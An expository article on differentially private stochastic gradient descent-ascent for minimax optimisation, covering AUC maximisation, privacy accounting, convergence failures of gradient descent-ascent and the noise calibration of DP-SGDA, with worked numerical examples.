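# Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimisation, and Its Limits on Non-Convex Losses

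## Minimax problems in machine learning and the definition of differential privacy

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent-ascent (DP-SGDA) is an algorithm for training machine-learning models on confidential data. It applies to minimax problems, where training minimises a loss over one set of variables while maximising it over another. At each step, the algorithm computes gradients on a random batch of records, adds Gaussian noise to them, then moves the first set of variables down its gradient and the second set up its own. The noise limits how much the trained model can reveal about any one person in the data, but it also makes the model less accurate. Most of the theory is about how much accuracy is lost at a given level of privacy. Researchers have answered this fairly completely for losses that are convex in the first set of variables and concave in the second, but only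 partially for the losses of neural networks.

### The minimax problem

Write x for the minimising variables, y for the maximising variables and z for one record, such as one patient's file. A loss function f(x, y; z) assigns a number to the record for each choice of x and y. The problem one would like to solve is the population problem,

min over x, max over y, of F(x, y) = E[f(x, y; z)],

where the expectation runs over the distribution that produces the records. Nobody knows that distribution. An algorithm has only a dataset S of n records z₁, …, zₙ, so it works on the empirical problem instead:

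min over x, max over y, of F̂(x, y) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, y; zᵢ).

A guarantee about F̂ does not automatically carry over to F, because x may fit the quirks of those particular n records.

Because the maximum is inside the minimum, each x is judged by its loss at the worst y for that x. This loss is the value function, Φ(x) = max over y of F(x, y), with F̂ in place of F in the empirical problem. Solving the minimax problem means minimising Φ, which is difficult because each evaluation of Φ requires solving a maximisation problem.

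In *Differentially Private SGDA for Minimax Problems*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) gave the first analysis of DP-SGDA's accuracy and listed the main uses of minimax training. In a generative adversarial network, a generator turns random noise into synthetic records, while a discriminator scores records to separate real from synthetic. Their formula uses x for the discriminator's weights and y for the generator's, the reverse of the usual convention. Private versions of these networks were an early use of DP-SGDA.

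Distributionally robust optimisation addresses models that do well on average but badly on some data distributions. Given k distributions, y is a list of k non-negative weights that sum to one, and maximising over y puts all the weight on the distribution with the highest loss. Fairness constraints can take the same form, with demographic groups as the k distributions. In adversarial training, y represents small changes to the inputs, chosen to raise the loss. In reinforcement learning, finding the best policy for a Markov decision process (a model of actions, random transitions and rewards) reduces to a minimax problem in which x contains relative values of the states and y contains long-run frequencies.

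### A worked case: the area under the ROC curve

If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a classifier that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive record gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one (Yang and Ying, 2022, *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI*). Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and random ranking gives 0.5.

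Let each record consist of features u and a positive or negative label, and let h(θ; u) be the score that a model with weights θ gives to u. Counting misordered pairs produces a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the usual substitute is a squared loss,

(1 − h(θ; u) + h(θ; u′))²,

averaged over all pairs of a positive u and a negative u′. This still has a defect. Each positive record appears in as many terms as there are negative records, so no single record has a loss or a gradient of its own. That is awkward for stochastic gradient methods, and worse for privacy, where the whole calculation depends on how much one record can change.

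Three extra scalars remove the pairs. Lei and Ying (2019), in *Stochastic Proximal AUC Maximization*, derive the result for a linear scorer, and the same steps work for any scorer. Let s₊ and s₋ be the average scores of the positive and negative records. Expanding the square gives

average pair loss = (1 + s₋ − s₊)² + (variance of positive scores) + (variance of negative scores),

because the cross terms average to zero. Each variance is itself a minimum: the variance of the positive scores is the smallest possible average of (h − a)², with the minimum at a = s₊, and the same holds for the negative scores with b = s₋. What remains is the squared difference between the classes. For any number t, t² equals the maximum over y of 2yt − y², with the maximum at y = t. Setting t = s₋ − s₊ and multiplying through by p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive records, leaves an average over single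 records of

f(θ, a, b, y; z) = (1 − p)(h − a)² 1₊ + p(h − b)² 1₋ + 2(1 + y)(p h 1₋ − (1 − p) h 1₊) − p(1 − p)y².

Here h denotes h(θ; u), 1₊ is one for a positive record and zero otherwise, and 1₋ is the reverse. The minimising variable is x = (θ, a, b) and the maximising variable is the single number y. Lei and Ying also include a constant p(1 − p), which Yang and colleagues drop because it does not affect the solution.

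To check the algebra on four records, suppose the positives score 0.9 and 0.7 and the negatives 0.4 and 0.2. The four pair losses are 0.25, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.25, which average 0.27. The class averages are 0.8 and 0.3, so the squared term is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. The variance within each class is 0.01, so the total is again 0.27. The best scalars are a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and y = −0.5.

### Classes of loss

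The difficulty of a minimax problem depends mostly on the shape of its loss. A loss is convex-concave if it is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. It is strongly concave in y if, for some fixed μ > 0, it remains concave in y after adding (μ/2)‖y‖², which means that it curves downwards by at least μ in every direction. The weighted-groups loss of distributionally robust optimisation is linear in y, so it is concave but not strongly concave in y.

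The AUC loss is strongly concave in y for any scorer h, with μ = 2p(1 − p), because y enters only through a linear term and −p(1 − p)y². Whether it is convex in x depends on h. With a linear scorer, h = θ·u, the first two terms are convex because they are squares of linear functions of (θ, a, b), and the third is linear in θ for fixed y. The loss is therefore convex-strongly-concave in this case.

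*Stochastic AUC Maximization with Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2019) replaces the linear scorer with a neural network, so the loss is no longer convex in x and becomes nonconvex-strongly-concave. A toy network with two weights and h = θ₁θ₂u shows why convexity fails. When u = 1 and a = 1, the term (h − a)² is zero at θ = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but one at their midpoint (0, 0), and a convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. Liu and colleagues recover fast convergence only by also assuming the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which every stationary point is a global minimum. Yang and colleagues point out that without convexity, a saddle point, which is a pair (x, y) that neither side can improve by changing its own variable alone, may not exist.

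Two more quantities run through the theory. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two points. The condition number is κ = L/μ. With strong concavity each x has exactly one best response ŷ(x), and in the AUC problem it is s₋ − s₊. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Rates of Differentially Private Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, use a lemma from the non-private literature that ties these together:

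- ŷ(x) moves at most κ times as far as x does.
- Φ is smooth, with constant L(1 + κ).
- The gradient of Φ at x is the gradient of the loss in x alone, taken at y = ŷ(x).

An algorithm that keeps y close to ŷ(x) computes nearly the right gradient for Φ. A large κ makes it harder to keep y close, because ŷ(x) moves faster as x changes.

The size of κ depends on whether smoothness is assumed for every record's loss or only for the average over the dataset. Yang and colleagues require every record's loss to be L-smooth. For a positive record, the AUC loss has second derivative 2(1 − p) in a, so κ is at least 1/p, or 100 when one record in a hundred is positive. Zhang and colleagues require only the average to be smooth. In the average, a factor p(1 − p) multiplies every term and cancels out of κ. The difference matters because AUC is mainly used for unbalanced data and the guarantees contain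 powers of κ.

### Why a trained model can reveal its data

A trained model is a function of its training records, so publishing the model can reveal information about them. In the AUC problem, suppose a hospital keeps θ fixed and, after each admission, refits and publishes a and b, the average scores of its positive and negative patients. With 100 positive patients a is 0.620, and after one new patient it is 0.623. The new patient's score is then 101 × 0.623 − 100 × 0.620 = 0.923. Because a changed and b did not, the update also reveals that the new patient's diagnosis is positive.

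*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) describes a differencing attack on ordinary database queries. Subtracting the number of people with the sickle cell trait who are not named X from the number of all people with the trait reveals whether X has it. The book also describes a statistical technique that can detect whether a person's DNA was in a disease study, using only the study's published averages and that person's genome. Removing names also gives little protection. Other researchers identified Netflix subscribers in an "anonymised" set of viewing histories by matching it against public film ratings.

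A neural network's weights are harder to interpret than an average, but there are far more of them. A large network can also fit individual records closely, so its loss tends to be lower on training records than on new ones. That gap alone can be enough to test whether somebody's record was in the data. A kernel support vector machine exposes its data more directly, because its published form contains some training records verbatim.

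### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits all such attacks by bounding how much the output can depend on any one record. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it, but that a lack of standards makes vendors' claims hard to compare. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the agency's response to this problem.

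Two datasets S and S′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set O of possible outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no output is more than 2.72 times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour. An observer who initially thought the two datasets equally likely to be the real one could be at most 73% confident in either after seeing the output. δ is roughly the probability that this bound fails. It has to be much smaller than 1/n, because an algorithm that publishes one random record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, suggests ε around 1 and δ of at most 10⁻⁶ as typical values.

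Differential privacy does not protect people from every consequence of a study that they might object to. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance premium may rise. Dwork and Roth do not count this as a privacy breach, since the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record.

Some authors take "differ in one record" to mean that one record is replaced, while others take it to mean that one is added or removed. Steinke shows that a replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so an (ε, δ) guarantee for adding or removing a record gives only a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacing one. A reader comparing two published values of ε should first check which definition each uses. The examples below use replacement.

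Making a computation private requires knowing its sensitivity Δ, the largest distance its result can move between neighbouring datasets. If no record's gradient is longer than C, replacing one record in a batch of m moves the average gradient by at most 2C/m. The limit C may come from an assumption about the loss or from clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than C to length C. The AUC loss needs clipping or a bounded domain, because its gradients grow with the scores.

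Another difficulty with the AUC loss is that p is the fraction of positive records in the empirical problem, so changing one label shifts p by 1/n and alters the loss of every other record. The effect is small, but it occurs at every step, even when the batch does not contain the changed record. The 2C/m bound is strictly correct only if p is a public constant. Yang and colleagues define p as a probability, which fits their proof, but if code estimates p from the confidential data, the privacy analysis must account for that estimate separately.

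The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the result. Steinke's simple sufficient condition is

σ² = 2Δ²(log(1/δ) + ε)/ε².

Suppose 1,000 records have gradients of length at most 1, and their average is released once with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The sensitivity Δ is then 0.002. Steinke's condition gives a noise standard deviation of σ = 5.4Δ, or about 0.011. His exact formula, which has no closed-form solution for σ, gives 4.2Δ, or 0.0084. The version in Zhang and colleagues' paper gives 10.6Δ. All three satisfy the privacy guarantee, but the last adds about two and a half times as much noise as necessary.

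### Many noisy steps

Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one uses the data again. Composition theorems bound the total. The basic one adds up the parameters, so 100 steps at ε = 0.1 cost ε = 10. Advanced composition exploits the fact that the random losses of privacy at different steps partly cancel. For T steps, each with parameter ε₀ and no δ of its own, it gives

ε = Tε₀²/2 + ε₀√(2T log(1/δ)).

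For the same 100 steps, with δ = 10⁻⁶, that comes to 5.8. For ten steps it comes to 1.7, which is worse than the 1.0 from plain addition, so neither theorem always gives the better bound.

The rule is simpler for Gaussian noise. T releases give the same privacy guarantee as one release with √T times the sensitivity. Releasing the average gradient of the 1,000 records 100 times, at the same total ε and δ as before, therefore requires ten times the noise, or σ = 0.084 per coordinate. Because noise is added to every coordinate, the noise vector's length is about σ√d. For a model with 10,000 weights, this is about 8, whereas the gradient's length is at most 1. This growth with dimension is the source of the √d in many bounds on private optimisation.

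Random batches recover some of the loss. If a step is (ε, δ)-private for the records in its batch, and each record has probability q of being in the batch, then the step is (ε′, δ′)-private for the whole dataset, with

ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ.

Steinke's proof covers batches of fixed size when neighbours differ by replacement, and batches that include each record independently when neighbours differ by addition or removal. With batches of 10 from the 1,000 records, q is 0.01. A step with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ improves to ε′ = 0.017 and δ′ = 10⁻⁸. A hundred such steps have a total ε of 1.7 by addition and 0.91 by advanced composition, with a total δ of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Without subsampling, the total ε would be about 100.

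Sampling small batches helps privacy less than it seems to. An average over 10 records has sensitivity 0.2, a hundred times that of the full average, so each step needs σ = 0.84 per coordinate. In Steinke's general estimate for the whole run, ε is proportional to qΔ√T/σ, up to logarithmic factors. Substituting q = m/n and Δ = 2C/m gives 2C√T/(nσ), which does not depend on the batch size m. Small batches therefore mainly save computation, as long as σ is large compared with the sensitivity of one batch.

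The figure of 0.91 is also pessimistic, because the calculation converts to (ε, δ) at every step and again at the end, and pays a logarithmic factor each time. The moments accountant, which both Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use, converts only once. It tracks M(λ), the logarithm of the expected λ-th power of the ratio between the output's probabilities under S and S′. These quantities add up over steps, and the final conversion is

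δ = min over λ of exp(M(λ) − λε).

Both papers print this formula without the exponential. It is a misprint, since the proof in Yang and colleagues uses the correct form.

The last tool is post-processing, which means that any computation on a private output is private with the same ε and δ, provided it does not use the data again. Once the gradients have noise added, updating the weights, averaging the iterates and publishing the final model cause no further privacy loss. The condition matters in minimax problems because the best y for the current x is often easy to compute from the data. In the AUC problem, it is the difference between two average scores. Those averages come from the confidential records, so the maximising side needs noise too. The guarantee does not cover an algorithm that computes them exactly and uses them in the next update of x.

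## How gradient descent-ascent works and where it fails to converge

Gradient descent-ascent runs gradient descent on x and gradient ascent on y side by side. The simultaneous version computes both gradients at the current pair (xₜ, yₜ) and then moves both variables with step size η:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η ∇x F(xₜ, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η ∇y F(xₜ, yₜ).

The alternating version updates x first and then computes the gradient for y at the new x, so its second line contains F(xₜ₊₁, yₜ). If x and y must stay in bounded sets, each update ends with a projection, which replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point in it.

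SGDA uses the same updates, but replaces each gradient with the average gradient over a random batch of m records. This average equals the full gradient in expectation, so SGDA is gradient descent-ascent with mean-zero noise added to the gradients. Here F is the loss that the batches estimate, either population or empirical. The two variables can have different step sizes, which matters mostly for nonconvex-strongly-concave losses.

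Gradient descent with a small enough step always makes progress on a smooth convex function, but gradient descent-ascent may not, even on very simple losses.

### Rotation on f(x, y) = xy

Let x and y be single numbers and let the loss be xy. It is linear in each variable, hence convex-concave, and its only saddle point is (0, 0). The gradient in x is y and the gradient in y is x, so the simultaneous update is x − ηy for x and y + ηx for y. The new squared distance from the saddle point is

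(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

Every step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, a hundred steps multiply the squared distance by 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 and the distance by about 1.64.

The direction of movement, (−y, x), is always at right angles to the line from the saddle point to (x, y), so each step follows the tangent of a circle around the saddle point and lands slightly outside it. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never turn it inwards. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) shows the same failure on every bilinear problem, meaning every loss of the form xᵀBy for a matrix B, and for any schedule of non-negative steps, including unequal and decreasing ones. For xy, this happens because a step with sizes α for x and β for y multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + αβ, and a map that never shrinks areas cannot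 bring a whole region of starting points into the saddle point.

Alternating updates do better, but they do not converge either. They leave x² + y² − ηxy unchanged, which keeps the iterates on an ellipse around the saddle point. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the iterates remain bounded but do not converge to it.

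Now add independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to both gradients. The noise is independent of the current point, so the cross terms vanish in expectation and each noise contributes η²σ². Writing rₜ for the expected squared distance after t steps of the simultaneous version,

rₜ₊₁ = (1 + η²) rₜ + 2η²σ², which gives r_T = (1 + η²)ᵀ (r₀ + 2σ²) − 2σ².

From a starting distance of 1, with η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the expected squared distance after a hundred steps is 6.11, compared with 2.70 without noise. The rotation amplifies the accumulated noise. With alternating updates, the noise accumulates without being amplified, and the expected value of x² + y² − ηxy rises by 2η²σ² per step, from 1 to 3 over a hundred steps. If x and y each have d coordinates and the loss is their inner product, the noise terms are d times as large in both cases.

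### Why the average converges

Because the iterates rotate around the saddle point, an obvious remedy is to average them. On xy, the average can be calculated exactly. The simultaneous update adds ηxₜ to y at each step, so summing over T steps gives y_T − y₀ = ηT x̄, where x̄ is the average of the x iterates. The same sum for x gives x₀ − x_T = ηT ȳ. The average's distance from the saddle point at the origin is therefore the distance between the first and last iterates, divided by ηT.

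Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the hundredth iterate is 1.64 from the saddle point and the average is 0.26 away. After a thousand steps, the iterate is 145 away and the average 1.44. Averaging only divides by T, while the iterates grow geometrically, so it works only if something keeps them bounded.

With alternating updates, the average of the iterates approaches the saddle point at rate 1/T. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proves this rate for games whose equilibrium lies in the interior of the strategy sets, and *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games* (2026) extends it to matrix games in general. Both results are for exact gradients.

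For simultaneous updates the usual way to bound the iterates is projection. If |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1 in the xy problem, the iterates still cycle, as Shugart and Altschuler point out, but the average converges. A general theorem covers every convex-concave loss on a bounded domain. It measures the quality of a pair (x̄, ȳ) by the gap,

max over y of F(x̄, y) − min over x of F(x, ȳ),

which is zero exactly at a saddle point. The proof takes four steps. Write wₜ for the pair (xₜ, yₜ), gₜ for the vector (∇x F, −∇y F) at wₜ, D for the largest distance between two points of the domain and G for the largest length of gₜ. Let v = (x, y) be any fixed pair in the domain.

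1. Projection never moves a point further from v, so expanding the square gives ‖wₜ₊₁ − v‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − v‖² − 2η gₜ·(wₜ − v) + η²G².
2. Summing over T steps cancels all the distances except the first and last. The average of gₜ·(wₜ − v) is then at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.
3. A convex function lies above its tangents and a concave one below. Applied to x and y separately, this gives gₜ·(wₜ − v) ≥ F(xₜ, y) − F(x, yₜ).
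4. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values, and the reverse holds for a concave one. Hence F(x̄, y) − F(x, ȳ) is also at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

Since v was arbitrary, the bound holds for the worst y and the best x, and so for the gap. With η = D/(G√T), the bound becomes DG/√T. In the xy problem on the square, D is 2√2, G is √2 and the gap is |x̄| + |ȳ|, so 1,600 steps with η = 0.05 guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

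With stochastic gradients, G² bounds the expected squared length of the noisy gradient. The noise in step 2 averages to zero for a fixed v, but the worst v depends on the iterates and therefore on the noise. Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Stochastic Approximation*, handle this dependence with a lemma that gives a bound about 3.2 times as large as for exact gradients, still with a rate of 1/√T.

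The theorem does not require F to be smooth, and a step size that is too large or too small by a factor of ten makes the bound at most ten times worse. For distributionally robust optimisation over k groups, Nemirovski and colleagues replace the projected step on the group weights with a multiplicative one, so the bound grows with √(log k) instead of √k. They also note that, for convex minimisation from noisy gradients, no method can improve on 1/√T by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. Minimisation is the special case of a minimax problem in which y has no effect, so the same limit applies here.

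### Steps that stop the rotation

Several older methods change the step itself so that the iterates move inwards. The proximal-point method uses the gradients at the point where the step will arrive:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ₊₁ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ₊₁.

Solving these equations for (xₜ, yₜ) gives a gradient descent-ascent step from the new point to the old one, with step size −η. Such a step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², so a proximal-point step divides it by 1 + η², for any η > 0. The drawback is that the new point appears on both sides of the update, so for a general loss each step requires solving another minimax problem, with quadratic terms that keep x and y near their current values.

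In Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, two cheaper methods turn out to be approximations of this one. The extragradient method takes a trial step of ordinary gradient descent-ascent, computes the gradients at the trial point, then returns to the starting point and moves using those gradients. On xy the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the actual step gives

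x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy and y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 whenever η < 1. The extra term −η²x pulls x towards zero, and the matching term does the same for y.

The optimistic method avoids the second gradient evaluation by reusing the previous gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 2ηyₜ + ηyₜ₋₁ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + 2ηxₜ − ηxₜ₋₁.

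Optimistic gradient descent-ascent estimates the next gradient by assuming it will change by as much as it did in the last step. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) credits the method to Popov, who proved in 1980 that its iterates converge for saddle-point problems if ηL < 1/3, where η is the step size and L is the smoothness constant.

Shugart and Altschuler made unmodified gradient descent-ascent converge by allowing some step sizes to be negative. On the objective xy, the first step uses step sizes h for x and −h for y, and the second uses −h for x and h for y. Together, the two steps move (x, y) to ((1 − h²)x, (1 − h²)y), because the sideways movements cancel and leave only the inward one. Nonlinear gradients need a different, randomised schedule, and the guarantee is for the best iterate instead of the last.

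On xy, from (1, 0) with steps of 0.1 and exact gradients, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Gradient evaluations per step | Squared distance per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | × (1 + η²) | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1 | stays on an ellipse | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Proximal point | solves an equation | ÷ (1 + η²) | 0.608 |
| Extragradient | 2 | × (1 − η² + η⁴) | 0.608 |
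| Optimistic | 1 | × (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 in the long run | 0.608 |
| Negative steps | 1 | × (1 − η²)² every two steps | 0.605 |

These methods also improve the convergence rate of the averaged iterates when the loss is smooth and the gradients are exact. Nemirovski (2004), in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities*, proves a gap of order 1/T for a method that includes extragradient as a special case. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) gives a similar rate for the loss at the average of the optimistic iterates.

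### The last iterate under noise

Private training always involves noise, and noise removes much of this advantage. Suppose that every gradient in the extragradient method, at the trial point as well as the starting point, has fresh noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. On xy the expected squared distance then follows

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − η² + η⁴) rₜ + 2σ²(η² + η⁴).

The expected squared distance rₜ settles at 2σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), which is 2.04σ² for η = 0.1 and stays above 2σ² however small η is. Decreasing the step size over time does not help either, because whenever rₜ is below 2σ² the next step raises it. In strongly convex minimisation, small steps average the noise away because progress per step is proportional to η and the noise's contribution is proportional to η², whereas on xy both are proportional to η². With negative steps, the expected squared distance also settles near 2σ².

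Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, get around this by adding (τ/2)‖x‖² − (τ/2)‖y‖² to the loss for a small τ > 0. This makes the loss strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, which restores an inward pull proportional to ητ. They then run the stochastic extragradient or optimistic method as usual. If the number of steps T is known in advance, the last iterate's gap on a bounded domain is of order T^(−1/4). Otherwise, τ has to shrink during the run and the gap is of order T^(−1/5).

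A rough calculation explains the exponent 1/4. With well-chosen steps, noise leaves the last iterate at a distance of order 1/(τ√T) from the saddle point of the altered problem, and altering the problem adds an error of order τ to the gap. These two terms are equal when τ = T^(−1/4).

The best earlier last-iterate rate under comparable assumptions was T^(−1/7), from 2025. The average converges faster, at T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 100 steps with averaging and 10,000 for the last iterate. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives an Õ(T^(−1/4)) rate for bilinear games in which players see only noisy payoffs. Its players choose strategies close to a running average, so this result also relies heavily on averaging.

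None of these last-iterate rates is for plain SGDA. The quadratic term would also make plain SGDA contract on xy, but only for η < 2τ/(1 + τ²), so the steps must be very small when τ is small.

### What averaging requires of the loss

The averaging proof uses convexity in x and concavity in y twice, in steps 3 and 4. Step 4 relies solely on Jensen's inequality to show that a low average loss over the run implies a low loss at the average point. This implication can fail without convexity, as it does for the two-weight network from the AUC example. A run that splits its steps evenly between the equivalent weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has an average error of zero, but the average of its weights is (0, 0), where the error is one.

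Larger networks have many more symmetries of this kind. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight vector but not the network's output, and the midpoint between the two weight vectors usually gives a different and worse network. Shugart and Altschuler describe averaged iterates in the training of generative adversarial networks as "nonsensical models". The global guarantees for methods that correct rotation also assume a convex-concave loss, and on nonconvex-nonconcave losses the iterates can cycle even with extragradient steps.

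## Adding privacy noise to both updates

DP-SGDA modifies simultaneous SGDA by limiting the length of every record's gradient and adding Gaussian noise to both updates. Before training, the algorithm computes a noise level σ_x for the minimising variable and σ_y for the maximising one. It then repeats the following steps T times.

1. Draw a batch of m records at random from the n in the dataset.
2. Compute each record's gradient in x and in y at the current pair (xₜ, yₜ), and clip any that are too long.
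3. Average the m gradients in x to get g_x, and the m gradients in y to get g_y.
4. Draw a noise vector ξₜ with standard deviation σ_x in each coordinate, and an independent one ζₜ with standard deviation σ_y.
5. Take the descent and ascent steps with the noisy gradients, and project both variables back onto their domains:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ − η_x(g_x + ξₜ)) and yₜ₊₁ = Proj(yₜ + η_y(g_y + ζₜ)).

Clipping has to come before averaging, because the sensitivity of 2C/m depends on limiting each record's gradient to C. Clipping only the average would leave a sensitivity of 2C, because one record with a huge gradient could move the clipped average from one extreme to the other. With a batch of 112, this higher sensitivity would require 112 times as much noise.

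Clipping also distorts the gradient. Suppose three records have one-dimensional gradients of −1, −1 and 4. Their average is 0.67, but after clipping at 1 it is −0.33, so the step goes in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that no gradient is longer than a known constant, G_x for x and G_y for y. They leave open how accurate DP-SGDA is with clipping. In their experiments, they estimate the constants from a run without noise.

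After the last step, the algorithm can release the average of the iterates, the last iterate or one drawn at random. The theory for convex-concave losses uses the average, while guarantees for nonconvex losses often apply to a random iterate. The choice does not affect privacy, because it is post-processing of the noisy iterates. Picking the iterate that performs best on the confidential records does add to the privacy loss, because it uses the data again.

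### The noise formula

The privacy theorem of Yang and colleagues states that DP-SGDA is (ε, δ)-differentially private if each variable gets noise of

σ = cG√(T log(1/δ))/(nε),

where G is that variable's gradient limit and c is a constant. The theorem requires ε to be below a constant times m²T/n², which rules out very small batches and very short runs.

The formula follows from the moments accountant. Let s be the noise divided by the sensitivity, so s = mσ/(2G). When a step uses a random fraction m/n of the records, each gradient contributes about (m/n)²λ²/s² to M(λ), which equals 4G²λ²/(n²σ²). The batch size cancels, as it does in Steinke's estimate. Summing over two gradients per step and T steps gives M(λ) = 8G²Tλ²/(n²σ²). Setting the minimum of exp(M(λ) − λε) over λ equal to δ and solving for σ gives the formula with c = √32, or about 5.7.

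Each factor has a separate source:

- **G/n** is the influence of one record on the average gradient of the whole dataset. Twice as many records need half the noise, for the same number of steps.
- **√T** is the cost of using the data repeatedly. Four times as many steps need twice the noise at every step.
- **√log(1/δ)** comes from the thin tails of the normal distribution. Reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the noise by only 41%.
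- **1/ε** means that halving ε doubles the noise.

The dimension d enters only through the length of the noise vector, σ√d.

### A worked example

For ε ≤ 1 and δ ≤ 1/n², Yang and colleagues give explicit values of c = 8 and a batch size of m = n√(ε/(4T)), with a minimum of one record. For n = 50,000 records, ε = 1, δ = 1/n² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and T = n steps, the batch size is 112 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17G per coordinate. If x has 10,000 coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about 17G, while the gradient has a length of at most G. With a million coordinates, the noise vector's length rises to about 166G.

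A gradient can still be useful when the noise added to it is 17 times as long, because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and the gradient does not. If the gradient stayed the same throughout the run, averaging T noisy copies of it would reduce the noise to σ/√T per coordinate. Since σ is proportional to √T, this averaged noise does not depend on the number of steps. With the other settings unchanged, three run lengths compare as follows.

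| Steps T | Batch size m | Passes over the data | Noise per coordinate | Length of noise vector, d = 10,000 | Same length after averaging over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,118 | 11 | 0.017G | 1.7G | 0.074G |
| 5,000 | 354 | 35 | 0.053G | 5.3G | 0.074G |
| 50,000 | 112 | 112 | 0.17G | 17G | 0.074G |

The same cancellation limits the benefit of extra steps. Without privacy, the gap of the averaged iterates is at most DG/√T, where D is the diameter of the domain, so a longer run always improves the bound. Adding privacy noise means replacing G in that bound with a bound on the length of the noisy gradient, which grows like √T once the noise dominates, so the bound on the gap levels off at roughly 0.074GD. In this example, the noise exceeds the gradient after about 180 steps, and further steps improve the bound very little. The level it approaches is proportional to √(d log(1/δ))/(nε),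 which is also the privacy term in the convex-concave guarantee for DP-SGDA.

The constant 8 is cautious. If the algorithm used all 50,000 records at every step, its 100,000 noisy gradients, one in x and one in y per step, would together have the same privacy loss as a single release with sensitivity √100,000 × 2G/n, or 0.013G. Steinke's simple condition for the Gaussian mechanism then gives noise of 0.085G per coordinate, about half as much. The noise vector would still be more than eight times as long as the gradient. *Stability and Generalization of Differentially Private Minimax Problems* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) analyses this full-batch version. It avoids the condition on the batch size, but 50,000 steps take 50,000 passes over the data instead of 112.

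The privacy proof's main lemma assumes that batches are drawn without replacement, but the algorithm draws them with replacement. A record can therefore appear twice in one batch and have twice the assumed influence. In the example above, any given record has about a 12% chance of appearing twice in at least one of the 50,000 batches, which is far too high to include in δ. Yang and colleagues note that their sampling differs from that of the original moments accountant and state that similar estimates hold. An implementation can avoid this problem by drawing batches without replacement.

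The proof also adds the privacy losses of the x and y gradients as if each gradient came from its own batch, but both come from the same one. Treating the two gradients as one vector fixes this step and gives the same total to leading order.

### Dividing the privacy budget between x and y

The long-vector view also shows how to set the two noise levels. Dividing each gradient by its own noise level turns the step into a single Gaussian release with unit noise, whose privacy cost depends only on

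(G_x/σ_x)² + (G_y/σ_y)².

Any pair of noise levels with the same total gives the same privacy. If G_x and G_y are very different, equal noise is a poor choice, because noise suited to the longer gradient obscures the shorter one.

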